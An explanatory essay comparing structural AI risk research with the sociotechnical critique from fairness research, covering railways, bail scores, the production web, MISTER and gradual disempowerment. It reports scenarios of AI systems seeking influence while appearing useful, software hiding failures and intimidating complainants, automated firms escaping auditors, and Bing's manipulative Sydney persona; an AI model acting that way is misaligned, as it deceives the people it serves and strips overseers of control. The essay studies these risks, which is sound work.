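# Structural AI risk and the sociotechnical critique: where two research traditions meet and differ

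## What do structural-risk researchers and sociotechnical critics each study?

Structural AI risk is harm from artificial intelligence that arises from the incentives and interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, so that correcting one person or one model would not prevent it. The researchers who study it belong mostly to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale damage. The sociotechnical critique is the argument that nobody can judge an AI system's effects without also looking at the people, institutions and practices around it. It draws on science and technology studies, a branch of social science, and has become prominent in fairness research, which examines the unequal or unjust effects of algorithmic systems. Both groups object to judging whether a model will do harm from its behaviour in isolation. They come from fields that work largely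 apart. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classed about 95% of some 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics as disengaged from the other field.

### Terms

An AI model is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs such as a prediction or a paragraph of text. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make something people can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents. A program that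 reads the inbox, books a flight and pays for it meets this definition, but a chatbot that drafts an email does not.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, define an aligned AI system in the narrow technical sense as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, whether or not that is good. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a malicious operator can do more with a machine that reliably obeys. Some authors use the word more broadly, calling economies or states aligned when they serve human interests. Casper and colleagues warn that writers in this area use many definitions that are not equivalent, and alignment is an example.

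A unit of analysis is the thing a study describes and judges. For example, three researchers might study bias in software that ranks job applicants. The first might test the program on old applications, the second might watch how staff in a hiring department use the rankings, and the third might ask what happens to job-seekers when most employers in a city buy the same program. They could reach different verdicts without anyone having made a mistake, because the first judged a model, the second an institution and the third a labour market.

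A threat model describes what harm people fear, who would suffer it, what would cause it and under what conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses threat modelling to find concrete ways a malicious person could do severe harm with a powerful model, and so to identify which capabilities to test for. The choice of threat model largely determines the unit of analysis. Testing a model is useful to someone who fears that a criminal will use it to attack a power grid, but much less informative for someone who fears a race in which companies cut corners because their competitors do.

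### Accident, misuse and structure

By early 2019, analysts commonly divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, that this division missed a great deal. They describe misuse as the unethical use of AI, especially with malicious intent, such as forging a video or turning a small drone into a bomb that finds its own target. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits something. Analysts of both kinds of risk tend to look at the last step before the harm and propose remedies for that step, such as restricting the attacker's access to the technology or making the car's software more robust.

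Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which focuses on how a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people make decisions. Their example is the European railway system of 1914. According to one prominent interpretation of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so the case fits neither of the older categories.

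The example that involves AI concerns nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state deters attack because it could absorb a first strike and still hit back, using missiles and submarines that an enemy cannot reliably find. If AI improved the collection and processing of surveillance data enough, a rival could track and perhaps destroy those weapons. In a crisis, the first state's leaders would then have a reason to escalate before they lost the means to retaliate, even if they wanted only to defend themselves. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no autonomous weapon took part in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen.

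An investigator could identify who caused the war and learn almost nothing about how to prevent the next one. The engineers built a data-processing system that worked. The intelligence service used it to watch a rival, as intelligence services do, and the leaders who escalated had grounds to fear for their country. A wiser or gentler person in any of these posts would face the same exposed submarines and the same suspicious rival. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explained the difference between the approaches in terms of counterfactuals. Analysts of misuse and accidents look for one agent, a criminal or an engineer, whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. Structural analysts assume that in many situations changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so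 steep than what set the snow moving.

Existing social structures also affect AI. The article's example is from early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote a year later that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

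This case is harder for the structural perspective than the nuclear case, because the victim might have lived if the engineers had left the brake on. The structural claim holds only if it is about crashes of this kind rather than this one crash, since if the engineers were dismissed, their successors would face the same pressure from the market and from their boss. So "structural" need not mean "blameless", although some safety researchers hear it that way. Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took the word to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But the definition of structural risk depends on whether changing one actor would have reduced the risk, not on whether that actor deserves blame.

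Another forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, concedes that the category has vague boundaries if it includes only risks in which structural causes are especially important. Most harms have some structural cause when traced back far enough, and the Uber crash had structural causes but was also an accident.

The idea has nonetheless lasted. Shah and colleagues, with Dafoe among them, now divide AI risk into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They split what Zwetsloot and Dafoe called accidents into misalignment and mistakes, according to whether the AI system knows that it is causing harm its developer did not intend. They define structural risks as harms that arise from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's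 safety controls. Their paper excludes these risks because, they argue, each one often needs its own approach and the remedies often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can hardly supply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places effects on the labour market and on human autonomy under the systemic heading.

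*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, gives an example of structural risk. If many financial agents made automated withdrawals at the same moment, they could drain the available cash and cause an "agent bank run", even if each agent was doing exactly what its owner wanted. Other authors fear a slower and much larger harm, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles.

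### Abstraction and its five traps

Less than two weeks before the Lawfare article appeared, five scholars criticized their own field, fairness research, at its annual conference in Atlanta. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) challenges the habit of abstraction, which computer scientists learn in their first course. Abstraction means describing a system as a black box, using only its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. It is useful because a programmer who ignores where the data come from and what happens to the result can apply one algorithm to loan defaults, job applications and criminal records.

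Fairness researchers had carried the habit over to fairness itself. Many of them wrote a mathematical definition of a fair output, then built models that satisfied it or came close. Selbst and colleagues regarded this as a category error. Fairness and justice, they argued, are properties of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and a technical tool is only one part of such a system. They named five ways of going wrong, which they called traps:

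- Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system in which they want fairness to hold, such as the official who acts on a prediction.
- The portability trap awaits designers who move a tool from one social setting to another, say from hiring to the courts, where its assumptions may no longer hold.
- In the formalism trap, a formula takes the place of a concept like fairness, whose meaning also depends on procedure, context and political dispute.
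- The ripple effect trap is the failure to see that a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people and organisations that receive it.
- Designers are in the solutionism trap when they overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no technology.

Their running example comes from American criminal courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail, or keep the defendant in jail until trial. Many courts give the judge a score from a risk assessment tool, a model that predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear at later hearings. The tool's developers may offer a fairness guarantee that the racial disparity in treatment will stay below a stated percentage if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk.

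That guarantee holds only if judges follow the score's recommendation, and research cited by Selbst and colleagues indicates that they do not do so consistently. Some defer to the number because a machine produced it, others ignore it, and others depart from it in biased ways. In a hypothetical case, the tool assesses 100 Black and 100 white defendants and recommends release for 70 in each group, so it is even by this measure. The judge overrides 20 of the release recommendations for Black defendants and otherwise follows the tool, so the court releases 70 white defendants and 50 Black ones. An auditor who examined only the model would still find no disparity. The unfairness lies in the decisions to detain or release, which are what matter to the defendants and which the developers did not include in the system they analyzed.

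The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often this happens or how large the resulting disparities are. The argument assumes only that a person with discretion sees the score and then decides whether to jail someone. It also applies to problems other than biased judges, such as the well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Journalists at ProPublica showed that the score's error rates differed between groups, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was equally accurate for each group. Both sides had a mathematical definition of fairness, and mathematics alone cannot choose between definitions that conflict. Somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and in a criminal court those may well be the errors that keep people locked up.

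Ripple effects can also change the purpose of the court. American law recognises at least seven reasons to punish, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A dangerousness score used at sentencing measures only one of them, the need to keep dangerous people away from the public, and judges may come to give that reason more weight because it has a number attached. A county might also do without the tool and presume release for people accused of non-violent offences. Designers who start with the tool never compare it with that policy.

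Selbst and colleagues proposed that engineers draw a system's boundary to include at least one technical element and one social element, which in the bail case are the score and the judge. They did not go further because including every person and object connected to a tool would lose the benefits of abstraction.

### What the two arguments have in common

In both the sociotechnical critique and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, a model can work as its builders intended and people still come to harm. Both groups of critics also wanted technical researchers to work with social scientists. The differences appear when one applies either argument to the other's cases. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned accidental algorithmic bias as a risk suited to efforts by single companies or countries. However, a company that sells bail scores cannot guarantee a fair court, because it does not control the judge.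 Conversely, if one judge's prejudice produces the whole disparity, replacing that judge removes it. The harm then fails Shah and colleagues' test for structural risk, so a harm with causes beyond the model is not always a structural risk.

Critics have also doubted whether safety researchers look beyond the model in the right way. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extended the five traps to AI safety and criticized the field for considering ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". Structural-risk researchers have since written much about economies, states and populations of agents, so the criticism is worth testing again. Both traditions say that studying the model alone is too narrow, which leaves the question of whether they agree on anything more.

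## How did alignment researchers come to study whole systems?

Early work on AI catastrophe mostly concerned a single machine. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular, people ask a superintelligent computer to produce as many paperclips as it can. The computer kills them because they might switch it off and their bodies contain material for more paperclips. A researcher who studies this danger needs to understand the machine and its goal, and can ignore the labour market, the government and every other machine. From 2019 onwards, several writers argued that this focus left out other ways AI could do lasting damage.

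### Optimising what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expected AI to fail after it had spread through society. He rejected the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overwhelms everyone else.

Christiano argued that trial and error works for goals whose results can be measured quickly. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try dozens of messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he hopes for can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Machine learning automates trial and error on a vast scale, so he expected it to widen the gap between how well people achieve goals they can easily measure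 and how well they achieve other goals.

Institutions already rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Profit stands in for value to customers, and few complaints for good policing. Christiano thought such proxies would work for a while and then stop tracking what people care about. Software that searched hard enough for ways to reduce complaints would eventually find ways such as hiding failures and intimidating the people who complain. At first, the public would notice and respond with better measures or bans on particular abuses. But as the systems grew too complex for people to reason about, people would need machines to find the fixes too, and would have to judge those machines by another proxy.

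People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Many people would be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Christiano conceded that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, but he still expected people to end up with no real influence over where their society was going.

The second half of the post is closer to the older picture. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to get it. They would behave usefully until society could no longer recover from all its automated systems failing together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. But Christiano noted that the systems' reasoning could take place inside one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents".

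He placed the failure in companies, police forces and legislatures rather than in the laboratory, but he still traced it to the machines. He presented both scenarios as the main dangers if researchers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of making an AI try to do what its operator wants. His policing example suggests that solving it might not be enough. Software that suppresses complaints is misaligned if the police chief wants less crime, but if he only wants good figures, the software can do what he wants and the public will still suffer.

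### Several developers and several machines

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, considered what might happen once one person could reliably hand a task to one powerful AI system. They called this arrangement "single/single delegation", and counted a sufficiently united organisation as one person. Most technical work on catastrophic risk had focused on this arrangement, but they argued that it would soon give way to "multi/multi delegation", in which many people or organisations rely on many systems.

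Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is the expectation that one powerful AI system would likely lead to more such systems, or to more people sharing control of the first. Their reasons are mostly commercial and political. Outsiders would want a share of control over anything so powerful, and its creators might quarrel over how to use it once they saw what it could do. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups would have strong incentives to reproduce it.

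When several groups develop AI, a dangerous system may emerge that no single group built. "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" gives an example in which Group A releases an AI system that manages machine-learning projects online but lacks a key ability. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. The combination is "prepotent", the paper's term for AI that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could not stop. Group A could have tested its system thoroughly before release and found nothing wrong, because Group B's algorithm did not yet exist.

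A milder case had already occurred in the American stock market. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading algorithms from competing firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. People reversed the damage, but Critch and Krueger took the crash as a reason for pessimism about unplanned interactions between faster and more capable systems. As a reason for optimism, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. They declined to say which precedent would be the better guide, and recommended technical work on multi/multi delegation before anyone needed it.

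Two other passages anticipate later arguments. The first describes an economy of autonomous corporations that could sustain itself and expand without people. People would then have nothing to offer in trade, and so no leverage over how the corporations used land, water and air. In the second, Critch and Krueger wrote that fairness, accountability and transparency were not yet matters of human survival but could become so as AI gained influence worldwide. They drew a comparison with human institutions, which can endanger the public when people govern them badly.

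### Processes that outlast their participants

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tried to explain why harm of this kind would be hard to prevent. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter which people or machines carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Anyone who wants to keep one friend out of the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

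Critch applied the idea to an economy that gradually automates itself, in several versions of a story. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another, engineers go first. Either automated companies abandon slow human banks for digital currencies, or the banks automate to keep their customers. Every version ends with human extinction because competitive pressure to produce more works as a control loop, correcting departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, so a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that does not.

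He also imagined two countries that deter each other with automated systems for detecting attacks. If each system can launch an all-out retaliation, a malfunction could start a war that kills everyone. Putting officers in charge of the launch changes little if their orders are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Better sensors would lower the danger, as would any agreement that gave the two governments less reason to threaten each other.

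Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued that changing one agent's behaviour may barely affect a structural risk. Critch considered their view close to his own, but thought they had paid too little attention to the control loops that keep harmful patterns going. He recommended both giving individual agents strong preferences against harming humanity and reducing the competitive pressure on them. He wrote that, among people concerned with existential risk, mostly researchers in the humanities and social sciences were finding these processes, and he wanted more technical researchers to study them. He used the sociological concept of a field, a social arena in which the surrounding structure explains people's behaviour.

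### The production web

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) included the automated economy in a general classification of large-scale harms. They sorted the harms by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant to cause it. Their "diffusion of responsibility" category covers cases in which no company, army or movement is primarily accountable for the technology.

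Critch and Russell's first story under this heading could have come from fairness research. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant will be arrested within a year. People who resemble past offenders stop getting work, and some of them steal to live. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate. Unemployment predicts theft, so the police arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests feeds back into the predictions. Critch and Russell observed that part of humanity unfairly loses economic and legal power in this story, and claimed that all of humanity could lose it too. To show how, they told the story of the "production web", a version of the automated economy from Critch's post.

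The scenario begins when rival technology companies sell management software that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their staff directly. One company builds an engineering version, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Goods become cheaper, life improves in nearly every country, and most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, so few people have a reason to object.

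Automated companies also prefer to deal with one another, because human negotiators slow them down. Some firms keep their workers on principle, but they cannot match their competitors' prices, and almost all of them automate or close. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight then begin to trade with robotic factories that can make nearly anything. Together they supply everything each of them needs, so they no longer have to hire people or sell to them to survive.

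The companies pursue some mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned to do by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow the records, and even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the production web for food and shelter, while its factories use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Shutting it down would at best bring decades of hardship and perhaps famine. Critch and Russell compared this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees.

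Competition explains why a firm in this story replaces its staff, but not why it stops serving its owners and becomes harmful. A fully automated firm could trade as fast as its rivals and still spend its profits as its shareholders wished, and they would want breathable air. If the firm stops serving its owners because its software copied the habits of executives instead of learning what the owners wanted, then the production web is an ordinary alignment failure repeated across thousands of companies, and aligning those companies might prevent it.

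Critch and Russell mentioned the tragedy of the commons as the classic case of diffuse responsibility, and it can explain how the production web in their story could arise even if every company obeys its shareholders. Each company's share of the pollution is small, so its owners may gain more from production than they lose from the damage, and a firm that pollutes less has higher costs. But governments have long dealt with such problems through regulation, so the story also requires regulators to fail. In one of Critch's versions, they fail because countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and prosper, and stricter countries relax their own rules or fall behind. Critch and Russell therefore put much of their hope in regulation, and pointed out that the United States had no agency for algorithms comparable to the one that tests food and drugs. They presented the production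 web as fiction and did not estimate how likely it was.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) adopts a definition of existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Most writers on AI had pictured this as a single event. Kasirzadeh calls their view the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, as in the paperclip story. She contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions build up and interact over time, weakening the systems society relies on until a further event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

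The two hypotheses describe different chains of causes. A superintelligence could reach nearly every part of the economy and infrastructure at once, and each resource it seized would help it seize more. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb some part of society. The disturbances spread along particular connections and amplify one another through feedback. For example, a government may expand surveillance, provoke resistance, and respond with more surveillance. Each cycle leaves society less able to correct the next problem.

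Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" set in 2040. The scenario's name, MISTER, stands for six components, though she treats surveillance and trust under one heading:

- **Manipulation:** AI assistants and recommendation systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as the person responds, until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** Criminals break into household devices, and networks of such devices attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and people can no longer tell real documents and messages from forgeries.
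- **Surveillance:** Democracies and dictatorships alike monitor their citizens, who begin to censor themselves.
- **Erosion of trust:** Constant monitoring wears away people's confidence in one another and in the institutions that rule them.
- **Economic destabilisation:** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.
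- **Rights infringement:** AI systems collect personal data without pause and single out some groups for unjustified scrutiny.

An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents triggers the collapse. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have taught people to distrust one another and their governments, so efforts to restore order fail. AI faults that had seemed minor now spread through hospitals and communications networks. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The damage done before the attack is supposed to explain why nobody can stop the collapse.

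All six components are familiar from AI ethics. Before she builds the scenario, Kasirzadeh surveys research on manipulation, privacy, discrimination, job losses and other social harms. Writers on both sides had generally treated these harms separately from existential risk. She cites an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of AI's social harms. Kasirzadeh considers the separation unsound because the kind of harms Gebru studies could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears. Critch and Krueger had allowed for such a link in 2020, and Kasirzadeh describes how it might come about.

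Her scenario does not show that the early stages matter as much as she suggests. She writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile world, but the disturbance in her scenario is a set of simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy world. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the six components and how much from the attacks.

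Kasirzadeh also has to show that the collapse would be permanent, since humanity has survived the fall of many civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but societies recovered from much of it. She calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis further, and claims only that there is no inherent reason to find it less plausible than the decisive one.

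Christiano had also imagined a shock that strikes a society too dependent on automation. He thought this would differ from an ordinary disaster because powerful influence-seeking machines would remain afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them. Kasirzadeh's collapse can happen without machines that have their own aims.

### Outside the laboratory's scope

By 2025, researchers at a leading AI company were using the same ideas. Shah and colleagues made structural risk one of their four risk areas. They cite Critch and Krueger and note that most harm from failures of multi/multi delegation would count as structural.

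Google DeepMind's paper on its approach to safety describes structural risk as a much bigger category than misuse, misalignment or mistakes, but leaves it out and concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It also leaves out mistakes, on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe ones rare. Structural risks have no such standard remedy, and they often require norms and institutions that a developer can hardly supply.

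Shah and colleagues believe technical research will still help with structural risks. If developers learn to train models towards any target, even a vague one, governments can hold models to standards that nobody knows how to write as exact rules. They also hope wider agreement on good practice will prevent companies from competing by cutting back on safety.

This is a sensible division of labour for a single company. But if the company does its part well, it could add to the pressure on everyone else, because a reliable, obedient AI worker is what a firm in Critch's story would buy to keep up with its competitors. Time is also short. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, five years after their paper. The Montreal Protocol, Critch and Krueger's example of successful cooperation, took almost three times as long.

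Governments have also commissioned assessments of some of these risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* belongs to a series commissioned by the countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Their discussion of systemic risks is cautious about jobs. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, they found that demand had fallen for easily replaced work such as translation and risen for skills such as machine-learning programming. Newer research had found no significant effect on overall employment, though junior workers in some exposed occupations might be worse off.

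Their concern about human autonomy begins with individuals. According to The Safety Mag's *Frontier AI emerges as a new workplace hazard*, they warned that using AI could interfere with people's ability to make well-informed decisions and act on them. Computer Weekly reported that they also worried that reliance on AI could weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Critch and Krueger had called a similar danger "human enfeeblement" and proposed that societies track literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory to catch any widespread decline. Such tests would not detect the loss of influence that Christiano described, because people can think as clearly as ever and still have no say in what automated companies and governments do.

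## How does the gradual disempowerment argument work?

Christiano, Critch and Russell mostly used stories to describe futures in which people have no say in what automated companies and governments do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) sets out the reasoning as a general argument. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas wrote it with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, who had earlier worked with Critch on multi/multi delegation. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared later in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The six argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power.

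### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues refer to the economy, culture and the state as societal systems. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether a machine or a society, satisfies what people want, and leave aside whether it is just. They make six claims:

1. Societal systems mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
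2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do it explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
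5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the others.
6. If misalignment grows in all of them together, people would probably become unable to command resources or influence events. In the extreme, they could not even keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

If a government closes hospitals to save money, people can vote it out at the next election, which is explicit control. But even a dictator has a reason to keep some hospitals open, because sick people cannot work, pay taxes or serve in the army. This is implicit alignment, and it works without anybody trying to influence the dictator. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

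The first claim describes existing institutions too favourably. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts the paper's conclusion, replies that societies often serve people terribly and get by because they have so much wealth to waste. The argument can still hold if institutions give people only minimal protection, as long as that protection depends on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have seized property and committed genocide, but point out that even those states relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs.

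The inference from less labour to less influence is more doubtful. Pensioners do no paid work and heirs may never have done any, yet both groups keep their votes and their property. The inference holds only if their security depends on other people's work, which it partly does. Human police officers and judges enforce an heir's title to her house, and working people who expect to grow old vote for pensions. But nobody has seen what happens to votes and property when hardly anyone does paid work.

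### The economy

At present, people mostly produce things for other people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has changed little in over a century. An office worker can buy coffee because somebody pays her to work, and the farmer and the barista serve her because she can pay, whether or not they care about her.

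Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become able to do both, which would leave displaced workers without a more sophisticated job to move into.

They describe four pressures in this direction. As in Critch's stories, firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to faster rivals. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of education. Employers must also follow minimum pay and safety rules for human workers, few of which have an equivalent for AI. Finally, expecting automation can bring it closer. If students think software will soon do a translator's job, fewer will study languages, which gives employers more reason to buy the software.

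People who lose their wages also lose explicit control. Strikers have no leverage over an employer who can replace them at once, and a boycott by people with little money does little damage. A company that used to struggle to recruit because its business is harmful could staff itself with AI.

This recruitment example is good support for the claim that AI will follow harmful incentives more effectively, but it assumes somebody sells AI that will do the work. Developers can train their systems to refuse some jobs, as a conscientious employee might. But they may not if customers prefer obedience, and a perfectly obedient system would make the problem worse. How far the fourth claim holds therefore depends on what developers choose to build and what the law lets them sell.

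### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, for beliefs, practices and values as well as art. They borrow from cultural evolution theory, in which ideas and customs compete and the ones that spread best survive. Some spread because they help people, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, while others spread like parasites, by exploiting human weaknesses. But a custom that ruined its community usually disappeared when that community lost out to others, which limited how harmful a lasting custom could be.

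AI could remove this limit. If machines can write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without keeping its human followers alive. Machines could also test variations of a message far faster than people can learn to resist them. Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) he agrees that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and that culture without this constraint is more frightening.

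The paper's one detailed case is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered the text developers used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. This shows that a cultural pattern can pass from one AI system to another through training data. But people did much of the copying, because they found Sydney fascinating, and companies now usually modify their products to keep it from reappearing. Kulveit and colleagues say it did little harm.

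*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a larger role than the original paper does. It treats culture as the starting point of the process, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence that the process has begun, it says that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. Its only source for this sweeping claim is a book chapter from 2014.

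### The state

Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that governments became more responsive because they needed their people. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators need people too, at least to staff the police, and police officers can stand aside during a coup or refuse an order to shoot.

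AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons could do the work of police and soldiers without refusing orders out of sympathy with a crowd. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need another AI to understand their rights. Governments would have strong motives to accept these changes, since AI could make administration cheaper and no state wants a weaker army than its neighbour's.

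The closest comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison and claims that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are far from destitute. Those two countries illustrate the argument better than poor ones would, because they show that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them little say in politics.

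However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's institutions at the time the money arrives matter. Norway also still taxes wages and needs workers, and even the richest oil monarchy needs human police, so no rentier state shows what happens when a government can do without its people altogether. Mowshowitz doubts that taxation matters much, since citizens who pay little tax still have political influence. He thinks ordinary people's influence comes mainly from their ability to stop working or rebel, which AI would threaten even if the tax system stayed the same.

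### Why the three systems may not correct one another

A healthy system can repair an unhealthy one, as when governments regulate companies or public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. The incentives to adopt AI also act on all three systems at once, so there may be no healthy system left to repair the others.

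An attempted fix can also move the problem somewhere else, which the paper calls shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income. Citizens can then afford food and rent, but they depend on the government for the money. Because the government now relies less on their taxes, it has less reason to listen to them, and it can threaten to cut their payments if they protest.

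The same thing can happen with culture. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what counts as manipulative, which gives it power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power, but it would also expose the government to whatever the manipulative content had persuaded voters to want.

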